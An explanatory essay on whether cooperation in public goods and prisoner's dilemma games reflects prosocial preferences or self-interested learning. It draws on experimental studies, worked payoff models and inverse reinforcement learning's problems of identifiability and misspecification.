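# Telling Prosocial Preferences from Learning When Inferring an Agent's Values from Its Behaviour

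## The inference and the two explanations it can confuse

In a public goods game, each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to contribute, and the experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally among the group. The game is a laboratory model of taxes, pollution and other situations in which a group benefits when its members each give something up. People who play for money usually begin by contributing about half of what they have, and they contribute less as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 such games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. The average first contribution was 49% of the maximum, and contributions then fell by about 2.4 percentage points a round.

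A player who gives money to strangers may have a prosocial preference, meaning that she counts another's gain in favour of an option even at a cost to herself. But a player who cares only about her own earnings can make the same choices if she starts out unsure which choice pays best and learns by playing. The same problem arises outside the laboratory when an observer tries to infer what an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) values from its choices, because the observer cannot tell from the choices alone how well the agent understood them.

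### What a contribution costs and brings

Let each of N players start a round with an endowment E, and let player i contribute an amount g<sub>i</sub>. Her payoff for the round is

$$\pi_i = E - g_i + m\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N)$$

where m, the marginal per capita return, is what she gets back from each unit she puts in. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used an endowment of 20, groups of four and m = 0.4.

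Suppose that a player in their experiment moves one unit from her own account into the common pot. She gets back 0.4, and the three others also receive 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. Whatever the others do, her contribution leaves her 0.6 worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. A self-interested player who understands the rule therefore contributes nothing. If all four do this, each ends the round with 20, whereas each would have ended with 0.4 × 80 = 32 if all had contributed everything. A player earns the most by contributing nothing while the other three contribute everything, in which case she earns 20 + 24 = 44 and they earn 24 each. Economists call this structure a social dilemma, and it arises whenever m is below 1 and mN is above 1 (here mN is 1.6).

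An observer can use these figures to quantify a player's generosity, provided that the player knew them too. The altruism weight a is how much one unit of another's payoff counts for the agent, relative to one unit of its own. Giving a unit away is then worthwhile if 1.2a is greater than 0.6, or a is above 0.5. So an observer who sees a contribution and assumes it was an informed choice will conclude that the player values a stranger's money at least half as much as her own. But if she contributed because she thought it would earn her money, her true altruism weight could be zero.

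### Disappointed givers or slow learners

A fixed altruism weight cannot explain the usual pattern on its own. A player would give everything if the weight were above 0.5 and nothing if it were below, yet the average player gives about half. Defenders of the prosocial reading therefore add a concern for fairness. Burton-Chellew and West describe this account before disputing it. It holds that most players want to help but dislike unequal outcomes, so they try to give as much as they expect from others, or slightly less. This is called conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others do or are expected to. On this account, contributions fall because these players lose faith when their partners give less than they had hoped.

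Fischbacher and Gächter provided some of the best support for this reading. They asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders, who entered zero in every case. They also refined the explanation based on lost faith. Their typical conditional cooperator only partly matches the others' contributions, which is enough to make contributions decline even in a group with no free riders.

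The rival explanation is confusion, meaning uncertainty or error about which choice maximises one's own payoff. Players contribute at first because they misjudge what contributing costs. They then adjust by payoff-based learning, changing their choices by trial and error according to what they themselves have earned, and their contributions gradually fall towards zero as the cost becomes clear.

A player can overlook the loss of 0.6 on every unit she contributes because her earnings also depend on what everyone else gives. Suppose she contributes 5 in one round while the others contribute 15 between them. She earns 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 23. In the next round she contributes 10, the others happen to contribute 40, and she earns 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30. She doubled her contribution and earned 7 more, but she isn't shown that she would have earned 33 if she had contributed 5 again.

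The same two rounds show why the two explanations are so hard to separate. A player who learns from her earnings may well give more next time, because giving appeared to pay. A conditional cooperator will also give more, because her partners did. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, trace much of the long dispute to this overlap. The usual experiment shows players both their own earnings and their partners' contributions, and the two rise and fall together, so either could be driving the next choice.

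Much then depends on whether the players understood the game, and the two camps disagree about that. Fischbacher and Gächter set ten control questions, did not begin until every participant had answered all of them correctly, and thought it safe to assume that the participants understood the game. The questions were not trivial. One of them, reproduced in their *Web Appendix for "Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding"*, asks for a player's own income after contributing 0, 8 or 15 points when the other three players contribute 30 in total. The answers are 32, 27.2 and 23, so anyone who worked them out had figures showing that contributing more reduced her own income.

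But Burton-Chellew and Guérin reused those instructions, control questions and parameters, and found that 82% of their 616 participants contributed something even when their partners were computers, which could not benefit. Their screening was looser, since they revealed the correct answer after two failed attempts, but this seems unlikely to account for a figure as high as 82%. A more likely explanation is that people can do the sums correctly and still miss the general rule behind them. Estimates of how many players are confused also vary widely. Burton-Chellew and West report about 50% in the early studies and 4 to 10% in later ones that used contribution tables.

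Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment in which the economist James Andreoni restarted the game and cooperation resumed. Players who had learned for good that giving does not pay should not have started giving again. The restart is evidence against learning as the full explanation, but it does not show how much of the giving in an ordinary first round is kindness.

The choice between the two explanations matters in practice because they predict different behaviour. A disappointed giver should become generous again among generous partners, whereas a self-interested player who has worked out the payoffs should not, however generous the others are. Burton-Chellew and West conclude that if people are fair-minded altruists, a government can raise cooperation by encouraging optimism about how much others contribute, but if people are self-interested, it should use incentives instead.

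### Avoidance of extremes

Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010), in *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation*, proposed another source of apparent generosity, which requires neither kindness nor learning. Some agents tend to avoid the ends of the available range, whatever those choices pay. In the standard game, the selfish choice is to contribute zero, the bottom of the scale, so players can deviate from it only by contributing more. A player who avoids end points and contributes 2 or 3 therefore looks mildly generous in the data.

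Errors can also produce contributions that look like kindness. A player who picks a whole number from 0 to 20 at random gives 10 on average, or 50%, which is almost exactly where the 237 games begin. This doesn't show that the players choose at random, but it makes the opening average, taken alone, very weak evidence of kindness. A fixed dislike of end points could explain why contributions never quite reach zero, but not why they decline, since it predicts the same modest gifts in round ten as in round one.

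### The same inference in machine learning

Computer scientists call the task of inferring values from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action for how good it is for the agent. The *policy* gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error a policy that earns a high reward. In IRL, the observer has the policy, or a sample of the choices it produced, and looks for the reward function.

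The public goods game fits this description. The state is the round and what the player has seen so far, the actions are the 21 possible contributions, and the policy is how much she gives in each state. The observer wants to know whether her reward function contains anything besides her own earnings.

Designers of AI systems use IRL to infer what people care about from their behaviour, because they often cannot write down the reward they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as a case where the reward is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but no such formula is readily available for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance,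 hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Value learning in AI, which aims to have a system learn what people value instead of following a hand-written goal, depends on inferences of this kind. So does any attempt to judge what an AI system itself values from its behaviour. Both face the same difficulty as in the public goods game, because the behaviour of an agent that is confused or still learning reflects its mistakes as well as its values.

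To infer a reward function from choices, the observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's reward function determines its choices. The strictest model assumes that the agent always takes the best action available. A looser one assumes that the agent is more likely to take better actions, to a degree that depends on its choice sensitivity, β. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a further assumption common among economists, rational expectations, which holds that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions are correct. They call this a strong assumption, and a player who wrongly thinks that contributing will make her richer violates it.

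### Two ways for the inference to fail

A man orders soup every day in a canteen where soup is the only hot dish. He may love soup, or he may want something hot and would take any stew instead. Both preferences lead to the same order every day, so his liking for soup is not *identifiable* from these observations, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it. An observer could learn more from one day when the canteen serves both soup and stew than from a year of these lunches.

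This problem is severe in IRL. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour in any single fixed environment. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether rewards are counted in dollars or cents. The rest matters, and the observer can reduce it by watching the agent in more environments, just as adding a second hot dish helps in the canteen example. The standard public goods game is like the canteen with one hot dish because it offers no choice that would clearly distinguish between a wish to help, a misunderstanding of the payoffs and a dislike of end points.

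The other failure is *misspecification*, a difference between the assumed behavioural model and the way the agent actually chooses. For example, a woman who has just moved to a city drives to work along the river because she doesn't know about a direct road that is ten minutes faster. An observer who assumes she knows the streets will infer that she likes the view enough to spend at least ten extra minutes a day on it. Each morning she takes the river route, the observer becomes more confident of a preference she doesn't have.

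A model can also fit the behaviour well despite this mistake. Rawat and Rust discuss observers who make the problem solvable by assuming that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly while its rewards are false, and its predictions may fail once the environment changes. Their example concerns an assumption about the reward, but the same problem arises with assumptions about how the agent chooses. An observer who mistakes a confused contributor for an informed one can fit her contributions in every round by attributing some mixture of altruism and disappointment to her, and still be wrong about what she will do with new partners.

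Both failures are reasons to do the work in a certain order. The observer first writes each rival explanation as a model exact enough to predict particular choices. Before collecting data, the observer works out which quantities in those models the available choices could identify, because a larger sample cannot repair a design in which two explanations predict the same thing. Where they do, the observer runs controls that distinguish them, such as partners who cannot benefit, feedback that hides earnings, or a game whose best choice is not zero. The observer then fits the models to the choices, and finally checks the whole procedure on artificial agents whose reward functions the observer wrote, where a wrong answer is easy to spot.

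## Writing preferences and learning rules as competing models

To weigh kindness against learning, an observer needs a model of each that predicts actual contributions. Each model includes an objective, which is what the agent pursues, whether that is more money for itself, more money for everybody, or equal earnings. It also includes a procedure for choosing the agent's next action based on what has happened so far.

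A player in a repeated public goods game has some objective and usually learns something too, although debates about these games often treat preferences and learning as alternatives. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that players learn in both standard explanations of falling contributions, about their partners in one and about payoffs in the other.

### Preferences

The simplest prosocial objective is a weighted sum of payoffs:

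$$U_i = \pi_i + a\sum_{j \neq i}\pi_j$$

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the player's own payoff, the sum runs over everyone else's, and a is the altruism weight. U is the player's *utility*, the economists' word for the number an agent tries to make as large as possible. One more unit in the pot costs the player 1 − m and brings each of the N − 1 others m, so it changes her utility by

$$-(1-m) + a\,m\,(N-1)$$

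With N = 4 and m = 0.4, this equals −0.6 + 1.2a, which is zero at the earlier threshold of a = 0.5. The expression doesn't depend on her own contribution so far or on anyone else's, so such a player gives everything or nothing.

The weighted sum's prediction that each player gives everything or nothing is more plausible than it sounds, because an average contribution of one half can come from a mixture of people who do each. Janssen and Ahn (2005), in *Learning, signaling and social preferences in a public good game*, analysed data in which about 70% of contributions were at either the minimum or the maximum. But the weighted sum cannot explain a player whose contributions drift from 10 to 8 to 7, or who responds to what her partners do.

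The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed an objective that does respond to partners. Their player likes money but dislikes unequal outcomes:

$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{w_{\text{behind}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,\,0) - \frac{w_{\text{ahead}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(\pi_i-\pi_j,\,0)$$

The first sum covers the gaps between her earnings and those of everyone who earned more, and its weight measures how much she minds being behind. The second covers the gaps to everyone who earned less, and its weight measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

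In the public goods game everyone takes the same amount out of the pot, so two players' earnings differ by exactly as much as their contributions. If the three other players give 10 each and our player gives 4, she ends up 6 ahead of each of them. Giving a fifth unit would cost her 0.6 and shrink her lead over each of them by 1, so it is worth giving if w<sub>ahead</sub> is above 0.6. The same calculation applies to every unit up to 10. Each unit beyond 10 would still cost her 0.6 but would put her behind the others. She therefore gives 10 if her w<sub>ahead</sub> is above 0.6 and nothing if it is below.

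A strong enough dislike of being ahead therefore makes a player match whatever she expects from the others. *The stability of conditional cooperation* points out that such expectations don't change what a rational, selfish player does.

### Conditional cooperation as a rule

An observer can also write down the matching itself and leave the motive open:

$$g_i(t+1) = c_0 + c_1\,\bar g_{-i}(t)$$

The last term is the average contribution of the other players in the previous round. If c<sub>0</sub> = 0 and c<sub>1</sub> = 1, the player matches this average exactly. Fischbacher and Gächter's typical conditional cooperator, who matches only partly, has a c<sub>1</sub> below 1.

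Where players can only give or not give, the rule becomes a probability. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games*, each of 100 simulated agents has a personal threshold k and donates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(n-k)}}$$

where n is the number of agents who donated in the previous round. An agent with a threshold of 30 donates with probability 12% after 29 donations, 50% after 30 and 88% after 31.

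A rule like this describes what the player does without giving her reason. Inequity aversion would produce it, but so would several other things. The simulated agents just described gain prestige when they donate. *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* treats the others' average as a norm that the player has internalised. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) accounts for the same pattern by reinforcement learning. An observer who finds that the rule fits still has to identify the objective behind it.

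### Room for error

Nobody follows any of these formulas exactly, so a model that is to meet real data needs a rule for mistakes. The usual one uses the choice sensitivity β:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

P(x) is the probability of contributing x, and the sum is over all possible contributions. The effect on apparent generosity can be large. In the game above, a purely selfish player with β = 1 gives 1.2 units on average, because she can only err by giving too much. With β = 0.1 she gives about 7.9.

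### Learning rules

Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, two economists who study how people learn in games, modelled a player who simply repeats what has paid. Each possible contribution x has a *propensity* q<sub>x</sub>. After every round the player adds her earnings to the propensity of the contribution she made and lets all of them fade a little:

$$q_x(t+1) = (1-f)\,q_x(t) + \begin{cases}\pi(t) & \text{if she contributed } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

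The fraction f is how much she forgets from one round to the next. She then chooses each contribution with a probability proportional to its propensity. She doesn't need to know the rules of the game, or even that it has other players.

This kind of learning is slow when there are 21 options, since the player learns nothing about contributions she has never tried. A directional rule gets further on the same information by attending to changes:

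$$\text{next change} = \operatorname{sign}(g_t - g_{t-1}) \times \operatorname{sign}(\pi_t - \pi_{t-1})$$

A result of +1 means "give more" and −1 means "give less". If she gave less and earned more, she lowers her contribution again, but if she earned less, she raises it. The rule doesn't specify how much she changes her contribution, and it makes no prediction when either her contribution or her earnings stayed the same.

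If the others' contributions stayed fixed, a directional learner would soon stop contributing, because each unit she withheld would earn her 0.6. But their contributions also change. When she raises her contribution by d and the others' total rises by D, her earnings change by −0.6d + 0.4D. She will therefore mistake giving one extra unit for a success whenever the others' total rises by more than 1.5. Such errors are frequent in a group of four, so the rule predicts that contributions will decline gradually.

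A *belief learner* forms an expectation of what the others will do and works out what each of her own options would earn against it. A common version moves the expectation b part of the way towards the latest observation G:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + r\,(G_t - b_t)$$

With r = 1 she expects the next round to repeat the last, and with a small r her expectations change slowly. If the others give b in total, contributing x earns her 20 + 0.4b − 0.6x. Her earnings are highest at x = 0 whatever b is, so her expectations affect her contribution only if she has some other reason to give, such as a wish for equal earnings. So evidence that players learn what to expect from each other is not evidence that they are selfish.

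### One record under the rival models

Suppose an observer has the following three rounds from one player, with an endowment of 20, N = 4 and m = 0.4.

| Round | Own contribution | Others' total | Others' average | Own payoff | Others' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 8.0 | 23.6 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | 7.3 | 24.0 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 | 10.0 | 27.8 | 74.4 |

The first model is a conditional cooperator who matches the others' last average. She opens with 10, perhaps because she hopes for 10 from the others. She gives 8 after they average 8, then 7 after they average 7.3. The rule fits every choice to the nearest whole unit. An inequity-averse player with w<sub>ahead</sub> above 0.6 would make the same choices if she expected each partner to repeat the last average.

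A directional learner can produce the same record. The rule doesn't explain her first two contributions, which are trials. Her second contribution was 2 lower than her first and her earnings rose by 0.4, so she cuts her contribution again, to 7.

In round four, the models predict opposite responses to the partners' higher contributions. The others averaged 10 in round three, so the conditional cooperator raises her contribution to 10. The directional learner gave less in round three and earned 3.8 more, so she now gives less than 7. Only 0.6 of that gain came from her own cut, and the other 3.2 came from her partners' extra 8 units, but she doesn't separate the two and concludes that giving less earns her more.

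The record also limits how much a learner could care about others. Suppose she follows the directional rule but counts a change as a success when her own earnings plus *a* times the others' earnings go up, where *a* is her altruism weight. When she cut from 10 to 8, she gained 0.4 and the others lost 2.8. If *a* were above 1/7, she would have counted that as a failure and given more in round three. She gave less, so if she follows this rule, *a* is at most about 0.14. Small weights remain possible, and a learner with one would also cut in round four.

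Erev and Roth's learner is much harder to predict. If every contribution starts with a propensity of 24, about one round's earnings, and she forgets nothing, her most likely choice in round four is 7, with a probability of only 9%. Any contribution she has not yet tried has a probability of about 4%. An observer would need many more rounds to tell her apart from someone choosing at random.

Even with the sharper prediction, a single contribution of 9 or 5 in round four would favour one model without refuting the other, because players make errors. The studies below therefore fit their models to long series of choices by many people, though even then a good fit doesn't prove that a model is correct.

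### Two verdicts from public goods games

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared three rules in three versions of a public goods game that had the same payoffs but gave players different information. In one version, players saw only their own earnings and did not know they were playing with other people. In the standard version, they knew about their partners and saw what each contributed. In an enhanced version, they also saw what their partners earned.

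Burton-Chellew describes three rules in PsyPost's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015). Under the payoff-based rule, players continue with what raised their own earnings and reverse what lowered them. Under the prosocial rule, players judge success by how much the other players earned. The third rule is conditional cooperation. The payoff-based rule significantly explained players' decisions in all three versions, the prosocial rule in none, and conditional cooperation only in the standard version.

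Burton-Chellew takes the last result to mean that people in the standard game copy their partners because they are unsure what to do, and copy less once the consequences are clearer. This is plausible, but an effect can be significant in one version of the game and not in another without differing much between them, so a direct comparison of the two effects would be stronger evidence than the loss of significance. Displaying everyone's earnings may also prompt players to compete, as well as clarify the costs. That would fit the study's further finding that any social preferences were more antisocial than prosocial.

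Janssen and Ahn reached a different conclusion with a more flexible model. They used data from 278 people in eight treatments, with groups of 4, 10 or 40, values of m from 0.03 to 0.75, and games of 10, 40 or 60 rounds. Their model has three components that they could each switch on or off.

The first is a social preference. The player compares her payoff with the average payoff of the others, since participants in those experiments could not see how earnings were distributed among their partners:

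$$U_i = \begin{cases}(1-\rho)\,\pi_i + \rho\,\bar\pi_{-i} & \text{if } \pi_i \ge \bar\pi_{-i}\\ (1-\chi)\,\pi_i + \chi\,\bar\pi_{-i} & \text{if } \pi_i < \bar\pi_{-i}\end{cases}$$

The weight on others is ρ when she is ahead and χ when she is behind. If both are zero, she is selfish. If both are positive, she cares about the others' welfare whether she is ahead or behind, and if both are negative, she is competitive. A positive ρ with a negative χ gives inequity aversion, where ρ corresponds to w<sub>ahead</sub> and −χ to w<sub>behind</sub>. This one formula covers most of the objectives in dispute, and fitting it to the data gives the values of ρ and χ.

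The second component is a learning rule that runs from reinforcement at one end to belief learning at the other. Each contribution x has an *attraction* A<sub>x</sub>, which takes the place of U in the choice formula above. After each round the player updates it:

$$A_x(t) = \frac{\lambda H(t-1)A_x(t-1) + \left[\delta + (1-\delta)\,I_x(t)\right]u_x(t)}{H(t)}$$

The term u<sub>x</sub>(t) is the utility that x brought, or would have brought, given what the others did. I<sub>x</sub>(t) is 1 if she chose x in that round and 0 if she didn't. H(t) measures accumulated experience, and λ is the share of the past that she retains. The parameter of interest, δ, is the weight she gives to what the other contributions would have earned. At δ = 0 the round reinforces only the contribution she made, as in Erev and Roth's model. At δ = 1 she gives the others full weight, as a belief learner does.

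The last component is *signalling*. A player may contribute early in the hope that others will follow, and her reasons can be entirely selfish. Janssen and Ahn added a term to the attraction of x that grows with x and m, and shrinks towards the end of the game, when there is less future cooperation to gain. A signaller tends to give less in later rounds, as a learner does, even though she understood the payoffs from the start.

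When Janssen and Ahn treated all players as alike, the full model fitted best, ahead of selfish learning alone and social preferences alone. Their estimates of δ lay between 0.55 and 0.72, meaning that players gave untried contributions more than half the weight of those they had made, which is far from pure trial and error. When they estimated the model separately for each person, they classed most players as belief learners, a majority as inequity-averse, and fewer than 10% as simply maximising their own earnings.

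How much this means depends on the scoring. A model with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better, so Janssen and Ahn used two measures that penalise complexity:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln n$$

L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the choices people made, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter must raise ln L by more than 1 to lower the AIC, and by more than about 2.2 to lower the BIC when n is 80.

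One of their results suggests that the answer depends partly on how much data they had. They also sorted players into types, adding more until the score stopped improving. The best score came with eight types for the ten-round games and only two for the longer games. People may become more alike as they keep playing, but the longer games also had just 30 of the 278 players. In the published article, Janssen and Ahn (2006) kept the finding that players are belief learners, but concluded that the field still lacked a powerful method for choosing between such models.

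### Two-player games

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) tests selfish learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The selfish learner compares her current strategy with a slightly altered one and switches if the altered one would give her a higher payoff. The alternative learner searches in the same way but mostly accepts changes that bring the two players' payoffs closer together when they are far apart, and changes that raise their sum when they are nearly equal.

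To tell the two apart, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. A participant would earn the most against each program by cooperating in every round. Doing so led to equal payoffs against a "generous" program, but to the most unequal payoffs possible, with the program ahead, against an "extortionate" one. A selfish learner should come to cooperate with both, and a fairness-minded learner only with the generous one.

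Participants cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, those facing the strongly generous program cooperated 85.4% of the time, and those facing the strongly extortionate program 33.3%. They earned less than they could have throughout the experiment.

Participants who knew that their opponent was a computer cooperated equally with both kinds of program. Fairness explains this better than selfish learning does, since people have little reason to resent a computer's earnings. A defender of selfish learning could reply that the selfish learner in this test is unusually far-sighted, because she evaluates whole strategies over the long run. Someone who only noticed whether the last round had paid might never discover that cooperating with an extortioner is profitable. But if the extortionate program were merely harder to learn from, knowing that it was a program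 should not have led participants to cooperate with it as much as with the other kind.

In the same study's simulations, a prosocial learning rule could benefit the learner who used it. When two selfish learners played a game where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2, only about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation. When a fairness-minded learner replaced one of them, most runs did, and both players benefited. When learning rules competed over time, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, and the fairness-minded rule won if they had more than about 60. A person might therefore have acquired a concern for fairness because it benefits her in the long run, but the concern would still be part of her objective, and an observer would need to account for it to predict her choices.

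In *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas*, Wu, Fu and colleagues combine learning and preference in one model. They had 127 adolescents and 134 adults play 120 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Participants believed their partner was a person, but a program had fixed the partner's moves in advance. Each player received 4 tokens if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 6 and the cooperator nothing.

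In the model that fitted best, the participant has an expectation p that the partner will cooperate, and updates it after each round with the belief-learning rule given earlier. Good and bad surprises can move it at different rates. She also receives a private bonus ω, worth some number of tokens, when both cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 4p + pω to her, and defecting is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2. The difference between them is

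$$p\,\omega - 2$$

Cooperating always costs her 2 tokens, so she comes out ahead only if p, her expectation that the partner will cooperate, times her bonus is more than 2. She breaks even with a bonus of 2.5 at p = 0.8, but needs a bonus of 10 at p = 0.2. A low cooperation rate can therefore come from pessimism or from indifference. Wu and colleagues could estimate the two separately because they controlled what the participants saw of the partner. The adolescents cooperated less than the adults, and the difference arose mainly after the partner had cooperated. The adolescents had about the same expectations as the adults but a smaller bonus.

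One of the paper's reviewers objected that defecting always pays more, so the adolescents may simply have been responding to the incentives. Wu and colleagues replied that adolescents doing this would also have cooperated less than adults after the partner defected, and they found no significant difference there. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). Another reviewer noted that several versions of the learning rule had nearly the same AIC. Those versions all contain the bonus, so this matters little for the main finding, but it leaves open exactly how the participants learned.

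The bonus may also reflect more than a liking for reciprocity. A selfish participant who believes her partner is a person may cooperate to keep the partner cooperating, which would raise the model's estimate of ω. Wu and colleagues fitted a version in which participants take account of their influence on the partner, but it fitted no better, which is some evidence against this strategic explanation.

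### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in group size between the games. McAvoy and colleagues accept that selfish learning may describe behaviour in larger groups reasonably well. A player in a large group has little influence on any one partner, and she can punish a free rider only by withholding money from everyone. With a single partner she can respond to him directly, so her concern about how he treats her affects her behaviour more. Evidence for fairness in a two-player game is therefore compatible with evidence for payoff-based learning in a group of four.

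Belief learning also depends on what the players know, because a player must understand the payoffs to work out what she would have earned by choosing differently. All of the participants in Janssen and Ahn's data had already taken part in another public goods experiment, so they probably had less left to learn about what contributing costs. Their sample is likely to contain more belief learners and fewer confused players than a sample of newcomers.

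Feedback can also change which habits people settle into. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) had people interact in a competitive setting and found that those who had information about their own payoffs became less cooperative in the long run. People started with naive rules of thumb and later replaced them, but they were less likely to switch to a cooperative rule the more they knew about their payoffs. A rule that fits behaviour under one kind of feedback may therefore fail under another, even if people's preferences are the same.

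The choice of candidate models may matter most, because a comparison can only select a model it includes. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared payoff-based learning and conditional cooperation as separate rules, and included no model that combined learned beliefs with a concern for fairness. Janssen and Ahn included such a model, and it won, but they left out the directional rule. Wu and colleagues included learned expectations in the model with the reciprocity bonus, but their inequity-aversion model fixed the partner's expected rate of cooperation at one half. That model's poor fit may reflect the fixed expectation more than the dislike of inequality.

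A fairer comparison would combine every objective with every learning procedure. The selfish, altruistic and inequity-averse players would each be modelled as a directional learner, a reinforcement learner and a belief learner. If the inequity-averse models explained behaviour better than the selfish ones under all three procedures, the observer would have evidence about the objective that did not depend on a guess about how people learn.

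## Working out what observed choices can identify

Comparing objectives and learning rules is useful only if they predict different choices. The smallest case in which to check this is a player who has one unit of money and either keeps it or gives it. If she has an altruism weight a, the logarithm of her odds of giving is her choice sensitivity β times the change in her utility from contributing one more unit:

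$$\ln\frac{P(\text{give})}{P(\text{keep})} = \beta\,\big[-1 + m + a\,m(N-1)\big]$$

The term in brackets measures how much better giving is for her than keeping, in units of her own money. The log-odds of giving are zero when she gives half the time and negative when she keeps more often than she gives.

### Two players who give equally often

With N = 4 and m = 0.4, the bracket is −0.6 + 1.2a. Suppose the observer watches a very long series of rounds and the player gives in 40% of them, so her log-odds of giving are about −0.41. If she is selfish, giving is worth −0.6 to her and β must be about 0.68. If she is a partial altruist with a = 0.4, giving is worth only −0.12 and β must be about 3.38. The selfish player often errs despite having a clear reason to keep her money, while the altruist is nearly indifferent and seldom makes a mistake that loses her much. Both fit the 40% exactly, as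 does any other a below 0.5 with a suitable β. More rounds of the same game cannot help, because the observer has only one equation for two unknowns, a and β.

A second game with m = 0.8 changes the bracket to −0.2 + 2.4a. The selfish player now gives about 47% of the time and the partial altruist about 93%. About five choices are enough to put these predictions two standard errors apart. If L<sub>0.4</sub> and L<sub>0.8</sub> are the log-odds in the two games, the observer can solve for both unknowns:

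$$\beta = L_{0.8} - 2L_{0.4} \qquad\qquad a = \frac{L_{0.8} + 0.2\,\beta}{2.4\,\beta}$$

The second game helps because it changes the ratio of what she loses by giving to what the others gain. At m = 0.4 she loses 0.6 and the others gain 1.2, while at m = 0.8 she loses 0.2 and they gain 2.4. Doubling all the payoffs of the first game would not help, since both players would then give 31% of the time. A game with m = 0.42 would help in principle, but the two predictions would be 40% and 44%, so the observer would need about 900 choices to put them two standard errors apart.

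### Choice sensitivity that changes with experience

This calculation assumes that β is the same in both games. But a player who is still learning makes fewer mistakes as she plays, and may improve faster in one game than in the other. Keeping a unit instead of giving it earns her 0.6 at m = 0.4 and only 0.2 at m = 0.8, so she learns less from her earnings in the second game.

Suppose β starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount each round. At m = 0.4, a selfish player whose β grows by 0.1 a round has log-odds of −0.06 times the number of rounds played. A partial altruist with a = 0.4 whose β grows by 0.5 a round has the same log-odds. Both players' probabilities start at 50%, fall to 35% after ten rounds and reach 14% after thirty, so the observer can't tell which player produced the decline, even after recording all of it.

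Adding the second game no longer settles the matter, because it brings a second unknown β with it. All of the following players give 40% of the time at m = 0.4 and 93% at m = 0.8:

| Altruism weight a | β at m = 0.4 | β at m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 64 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.40 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.45 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The observer can no longer tell how altruistic she is, but can still set limits on a. As long as β is positive, a player who gives less than half the time at m = 0.4 must have an a below 0.5, and one who gives more than half the time at m = 0.8 must have an a above 1/12. Her giving 93% of the time therefore still rules out a selfish player who understands the payoffs. If she had given 47% of the time, the observer would know only that a is below 1/12. For example, a selfish player whose β grows by 0.1 a round in both games would be indistinguishable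 from a slightly altruistic one (a = 0.05) whose β grows by 0.11 a round at m = 0.4 and 0.25 a round at m = 0.8.

Limits like these are enough for some predictions. A player with a below 0.5 will keep her unit most of the time at m = 0.3, whatever her β, because giving is worth less than −0.25 to her. Rawat and Rust cite economics research that found that certain predictions about behaviour in a new environment hold even when the data do not identify the reward function.

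To recover a, the observer has to measure β separately in each game, at the same stage of experience. One way is to let the player choose between two sums of money for herself alone, one larger by 0.6. She will take the larger sum 60% of the time if β is 0.68 and 88% of the time if β is 3.38. The observer can then calculate a from the 40% giving rate at m = 0.4. This assumes she is as consistent in the game as in the private choice, which is doubtful, since two sums of money are much easier to compare than two contributions to a common pot. A closer control is to have her play the same game with computer partners, which cannot benefit, so that the altruism term drops out.

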